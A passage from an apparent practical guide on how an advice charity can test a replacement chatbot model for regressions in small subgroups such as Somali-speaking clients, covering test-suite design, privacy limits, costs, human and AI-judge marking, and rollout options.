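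Errors also need to be visible. In 14 of 180 moves that Kim's coders confirmed as genuine, the software had hidden the failure. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

The charity can then choose ten subgroups:

| Where it looks | Subgroups |
|---|---|
| Message logs | Somali; Somali mixed with English; very long messages; replies after a long break |
| Complaints and staff corrections | Two problems in one message; heavy misspelling |
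| Likely harm from a wrong answer | Eviction hearings; benefit appeals; violence at home |
| No particular place | A random sample of all messages |

The random sample gives subgroups that nobody listed a small chance of appearing. Automatic discovery methods can suggest more candidates.

Each subgroup needs about 60 cases. Collecting that many Somali messages takes nearly four months, so the charity has to start before the provider announces that it will retire the model. For rarer subgroups, staff and native speakers can write realistic messages. For each case, an adviser then lists the facts a good answer must include and the errors it must avoid. These lists need checking whenever the law changes, or the suite will mark correct new advice as wrong.

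Privacy law limits what the charity can save. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's version of it prohibit the use of data about health or ethnic origin except on specific grounds. A record showing that someone writes in Somali may reveal their ethnic origin, even though language is not itself on the list of protected data. The charity should settle its legal grounds before it builds the suite, and label messages instead of people wherever it can.

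It should also remove names and addresses from real messages. If it shifts all the dates in a message by the same number of days, the deadlines still make sense. For traits that a message doesn't show, such as a disability, the charity can ask volunteers who have that trait to write test messages. This avoids recording the trait for every client, but the charity then can't check how those clients fare in live use.

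### Running both versions

Each version is run on all 600 cases three times, for a total of 3,600 calls (600 × 2 × 3). Alternating between the versions over the same few days makes a temporary server fault less likely to affect only one of them.

For a rough cost, the charity can start from published token counts. On the instruction-following questions in Xu and Wu's study, GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 394 tokens of input and 1,453 of output per request. The charity's system prompt makes its input longer, so the estimate below assumes 1,500 tokens each way. It also assumes a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which the charity should replace with its provider's current prices. The times are assumptions too:

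| Task | Amount | Cost or time |
|---|---|---:|
| Model calls | 3,600 | $162 |
| Preparing cases, first time only | 600 at 10 minutes | 100 hours |
| Marking one answer per version | 1,200 at 2 minutes | 40 hours |
| Marking the other answers where the first two differ | 90 cases, 4 answers each | 12 hours |

Staff time is by far the larger expense. A charity that can't spare 52 hours for each update could begin with Somali, eviction hearings and the random sample. That would take 30 hours to prepare and about 16 hours per update.

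To save time, the marker reads the first answer from each version and checks the other two runs only if one version was right and the other wrong. The marker has to do this even when the new version did better. Rechecking only the losses would remove chance losses but leave chance gains in, making the update look better than it is. For cases with three marked answers per version, the majority counts, and each case enters the paired test only once.

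### Scoring the answers

Exact checks come first because they take almost no resources and always give the same result. Verint, which sells customer-service software, used several when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system handling 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company ruled out two models that couldn't keep to the required format. Verint also counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers and searched for unwanted phrases such as "according to".

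Exact checks can still pass useless answers. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave 50 harmless Somali prompts to four small open models and marked the answers by hand. Llama 3.1 8B answered mainly in Somali 90% of the time, but only 6% of its answers were on topic. Qwen 2.5 7B answered mainly in Somali 88% of the time, and none of its answers were on topic. A language check would have passed most of these two models' answers.

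Next, people should mark the answers in random order, without knowing which version produced them. If the charity has no one who both reads Somali and knows housing law, a Somali speaker can use the adviser's checklist to mark whether each required fact is present, and pass doubtful cases to the adviser in translation. At Verint, three assessors marked a sample together and agreed on rules for borderline cases as they went.

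The marker should then read all the negative flips in a subgroup together and note what went wrong in each. If 15 of 21 bad Somali answers omit the right to appeal, a new instruction might fix most of them, but it probably won't if the answers contain 21 different legal errors.

An AI judge should come last. Its errors make a real loss look smaller. Suppose it passes a share T of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones. Its overall pass rate is then accuracy × T + (1 − accuracy) × F, so:

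measured change = true change × (T − F)

Casey and colleagues measured T and F for several automatic measures by comparing them with human marks. Three of the measures below come from RAGAS, a widely used toolkit. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of a true change in accuracy that would show up in the score:

| Measure | Questions | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of a true change that shows |
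|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verint's own judge | Public | 88.3% | 10.0% | 78% |
| Verint's own judge | Customer service | 90.5% | 37.5% | 53% |
| RAGAS correctness | Customer service | 76.2% | 68.8% | 7% |
| RAGAS relevance | Customer service | 81.0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| RAGAS faithfulness | Public | 80.0% | 90.0% | −10% |

RAGAS relevance and faithfulness don't measure correctness, so a deployer that used them to look for wrong answers could see no change or even an apparent improvement. The figures are imprecise because they come from small samples. On customer-service questions, Verint's own judge could plausibly pass anywhere from 19% to 58% of wrong answers.

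With that judge, the charity's 30-point loss in Somali would look like a loss of 16 points. The charity could divide the measured loss by 0.53 to estimate the true one, but its evidence would still be much weaker. If the judge's errors on the two versions are independent, the number of cases needed rises from 27 to about 103. With 60 cases, the chance of detecting the loss falls from 97% to about 50%.

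### AI judges in less-resourced languages

These error rates come from one company's questions, and a judge that works in English may do much worse in a language with little training data. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five AI judges with people from five African communities who rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their culture. The correlations between the judges' ratings and the people's were 0.82 to 0.89 for Luo and 0.67 to 0.80 for Hausa, but only about 0.3 for AmaXhosa, where none was significant after correction. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as well as the Luo raters did, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the difference.

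Simpler judgements show a similar pattern. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges had to recognise whether a model had agreed to write misinformation or refused. They matched human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but did worse and varied more in Igbo. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95% agreement between a judge and a native speaker on whether English and Swahili answers had similar meanings. In one disagreement, the judge considered the answers similar even though the English one described people as "still learning" and the Swahili one dismissed their behaviour as childishness.

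The best result for a model judge in Somali comes from an easy task. Dahir had a pinned snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort 800 English and Somali answers to harmful requests into refusals, compliance and unclear text. Dahir, a native speaker, checked 74 and agreed with every label, but warns that most were either standard refusals or obvious nonsense. Only six complied with the request, so the result doesn't show that the judge could find a wrong deadline in fluent Somali. The judge's safety filter also left 34 of the 800 answers unlabelled. The charity's messages about domestic violence could trigger such a filter too, and a person would have to mark any that did.

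Researchers don't always make this check, even in less-resourced languages, where it is most needed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge ...* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual research. Eight had no comparison with human marks or known answers, and three of those eight judged less-resourced languages. The only sub-Saharan African languages in any of the papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá. The review also cites evidence that GPT-4 tended to score too high when people disagreed, especially in less-resourced languages. A judge with that tendency could pass many of the bad Somali answers the charity is looking for.

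Consistency between languages is not enough either, because a judge can make the same mistake in every language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges the same content in different languages and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. According to the review, the average across 25 languages was about 0.3. But *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that a judge was more consistent on a dataset where it was less accurate. Its kappa was 0.55 on a dataset where it was right 56% of the time, and 0.24 on one where it was right 74% of the time.

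The charity can test a judge before relying on it:

1. Take 30 good Somali answers and have a Somali speaker change one important fact in a copy of each, such as a date or the right to appeal.
2. Have the judge mark all 60 answers in random order.
3. Calculate T from the original answers and F from the altered ones.
4. If F is high, use the judge only to sort answers for human marking.

A leaderboard can't replace this test. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-5.2 to mark language-tutoring answers for ten African languages, including Somali, because GPT models led a ranking for African languages. Such a ranking measures how well models perform tasks, but not how well they mark other models' answers.

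The charity should also pin the judge, so that the same snapshot marks both the old and new answers. Otherwise, a change of judge could look like a regression or hide one. Yu and colleagues used three successive Qwen models to grade search results against a fixed list of questions. On one test set, exact agreement with human graders was 48% for Qwen 2.5, 15% for Qwen 3 and 56% for Qwen 3.5. The judge should preferably come from a different provider than the models under test, because models tend to overrate their own text.

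### Adopting, adjusting, routing or delaying

If no subgroup fails the gate, the charity can adopt the new version. Otherwise, the pattern of failures suggests what to try.

The charity can **adjust the prompt** when the failures have a common cause, such as answers in the wrong language, but this may not work. Casey and colleagues tried five revised prompts with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model, and none was clearly better on both of their test sets. One, produced by Amazon's prompt-optimisation tool, lowered accuracy on public questions by about 3 points. Two others raised accuracy on customer-service questions by 7 to 8 points, but the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to between 6% and 8%. After changing its prompt, the charity should rerun every subgroup, since an instruction that helps with Somali may make answers worse for another subgroup. It should also test some fresh Somali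 cases, because it wrote the new prompt to fix the old ones.

**The charity can route one subgroup to the old version** when the update helps most people but harms a group that software can recognise. For example, software can detect Somali without a record of who the client is. The charity then has to maintain two models, and the arrangement ends when the provider retires the old one. Someone at the charity needs to be responsible for switching before then, because software that makes switching easy doesn't ensure that it happens in time. Kim found that 70% of moves came after the shutdown date in projects that already had a layer for changing models, compared with 72% in projects without one.

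The charity should **delay the update** when several subgroups get worse or the errors are dangerous. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to test another prompt or model. If the old version disappears before the charity finds a solution, staff can answer the Somali messages themselves. There are only about four a week, so this may be easier than any technical fix.

### Moving live traffic

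In a staged rollout, a deployer sends a small share of live messages to the new version and increases it if nothing goes wrong. The charity receives about 190 messages a week, so a first stage of 5% would include about ten. The chance that at least one of them would be in Somali is only 18%. Such a rollout can catch crashes and unreadable formats, but it can't reveal a loss in a small subgroup.

The charity could instead stage the update by subgroup, moving English messages first and keeping Somali messages on the old version until the suite passes. Once Somali messages move to the new version, a Somali speaker could read every answer before the client receives it, which would be about 30 answers over eight weeks.

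The charity could also send each live message to both versions and show the client only the old version's answer. This tests the new version on current messages without exposing clients to it, and produces pairs of answers for the paired test. The method works less well for long conversations, because the new version receives a history containing the old version's replies, so the charity never sees how a conversation led by the new version would develop. If the model can book appointments or send emails, the charity must turn these functions off in the new version during the test to avoid duplicate bookings and emails.

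Running the two models side by side also means processing clients' private messages a second time, perhaps through a second provider. The charity needs to check that its privacy notice and contracts allow this. It can limit the data by copying only messages from the subgroups it wants to test and deleting the test answers after marking them.

### Tools and shared test sets

A simple spreadsheet can hold the whole suite, but some tools make the comparison faster. RETAIN, from the software company Adobe, shows two models' answers side by side and lets users define subgroups and save them for later runs. It also uses a language model to describe how the answers differ. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the tool with 12 people who had experience writing prompts. In 15-minute sessions, the participants found 165 errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet.

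RETAIN is more useful for noticing a type of error than for counting how often it occurs. In a test on artificial data, it highlighted only 38% of the answers that contained a given error, and 69% of the answers it highlighted contained that error. If 20 Somali answers omitted the right to appeal, RETAIN might find about eight of them. The charity should use such a tool to learn what to look for, then have a person mark all 60 cases.

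Providers' examples can be too simple to copy directly. OpenAI's *Evals API Use-case* (2025) shows developers how to detect a prompt change that makes outputs worse, using ten cases, one AI judge and one overall score. The example works because the new prompt contains an explicit instruction to write summaries that are too long. The example doesn't divide the cases into subgroups.

Charities could also share the work of writing cases. Mozilla Data Collective's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* contains 120 expert-written prompts about migration and asylum, with 655 rated examples. It compares answers in English with answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish, and includes ratings from native speakers and an AI judge. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, 12 of the organisation's linguists worked on the evaluation in 2025 with Taraaz,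 a non-profit that studies technology and human rights.

The dataset doesn't cover Somali, but the charity could have the prompts translated and replace the legal details. The scoring criteria, which cover practicality, accuracy, safety, tone, fairness and access to information, may be more useful still. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* turns them into written rules in English and Farsi, such as that an answer must show awareness of the risk of detention. The charity could adapt such rules for its own contract.

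Five advice charities that each contributed 12 Somali cases would have the 60 they need, and they could share one qualified marker. Each would still have to run the cases with its own system prompt. They should also keep part of the set private, because a provider might train on public questions, which would raise the scores without improving the advice clients get.

### What the suite will miss

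In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) uses the title term for failures during which every measurement looks normal. Such failures made up 53% of a collection of 36 public incidents, but one researcher assembled it from court records, regulators' filings and similar sources, so the figure isn't a general rate. Bajaj distinguishes failures that another test could have detected from those that no available data could reveal.

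A regression in an unlisted subgroup belongs to the first kind. If the charity never thought of deaf clients whose first language is a sign language, it may have no cases that resemble their written English. The random sample of 60 messages would contain about one from a group that makes up 2% of clients. If the charity learns of such a group from a complaint or a caseworker, it can add 60 cases for that group and compare the two versions, provided it can still run the old one.

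The charity should save the old version's answers to the whole suite, along with the prompts, settings and marks, before that version is retired. Otherwise it may be unable to measure a regression. It could mark the new version's answers and find that 60% are right, but it couldn't tell whether the old version would have done better.

The old version's saved answers to the suite don't help with a subgroup the charity discovers later. To prepare for that, the charity could run the old version once, before it is retired, on as many cleaned messages as privacy law allows and save the answers. At the prices assumed above, this would cost about $450 for 10,000 messages, and the answers don't need to be marked right away. If a caseworker notices a problem six months later, the charity can pick out the relevant messages, run the new version on them and pay someone to mark only those pairs of answers.
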